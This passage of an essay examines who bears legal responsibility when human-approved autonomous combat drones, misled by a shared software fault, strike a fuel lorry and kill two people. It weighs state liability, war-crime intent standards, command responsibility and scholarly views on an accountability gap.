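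Human error is a good reason not to compare UCAVs with a perfect human. It does not support the claim that human approval prevents over-trust, because people who make mistakes will also miss some of the machine's. Commanders need to know how often the pilot and the UCAVs are wrong at the same time, which they can learn only by testing the whole team.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Suppose three UCAVs each classify a vehicle as a launcher. The pilot has been trained to approve a strike when three aircraft give the same classification and nothing in the picture contradicts it. The pilot approves the strike, which kills two people in what turns out to be a fuel lorry. Investigators later find that a software fault caused all three aircraft to misclassify it.

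Under the official American position, as the Pentagon official described it to NOTUS, the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Under the UN draft, too, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Both rule out blaming the UCAV, but neither establishes which person is at fault or whether anyone is.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for its armed forces' violations of the laws of war whether or not the pilot is personally guilty. But a mistaken strike is not always a violation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they are judged on the information they reasonably had at the time. If it was reasonable to rely on three aircraft that agreed, the state may owe the victims' families nothing under these rules, though it can choose to pay them.

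Convicting the pilot of a war crime would be very difficult. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge, and this pilot honestly believed the lorry was a launcher. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that it was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but many lawyers read the ICC's statute more strictly. The difference would matter for a pilot who knew that the classifier failed in dust and approved a strike in dust anyway, but not for one who followed training that seemed sound.

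National military law can punish less serious faults. After Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted no one. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Even against a charge of negligence, a pilot who relied on the UCAVs in the way they had been trained to has a good defence.

The next people to consider are those who wrote the training, tested the software or sent the team out. A commander who knew about the fault and kept quiet could be directly responsible. But the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, does not apply if the pilot committed no crime. And if the fault came from many small decisions by engineers and testers, perhaps no one person was careless enough to punish.

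The main disagreement is whether this leaves a gap in the law. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that there is none, because a human still decides to use the weapon and can answer for that decision. Rebecca Crootof argued in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could do serious wrong without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and proposed making states pay for such harm without proof of a crime. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots holds in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

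Schmitt's argument works best when the person who used the weapon knew how reliable it was. In the example, the pilot did not know, and the training gave a false impression of its reliability. Crootof's proposal fits this case better because the families would not have to find a guilty individual. The state would pay, since it chose the software and the training.

Pilots may also be blamed too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. If pilots expect punishment for approving a wrong strike but not for refusing a right one, they will refuse too often, and some of the launchers they spare will kill people. If they expect protection whenever they follow the machine, they have little reason to check it. To judge a pilot fairly, investigators would need to know what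 the pilot saw, how long the pilot had to decide and what the pilot had been taught about that kind of target. The record-keeping in the Senate bill would preserve the data and logic behind the UCAVs' choice, but investigators would also need a record of the pilot's display.
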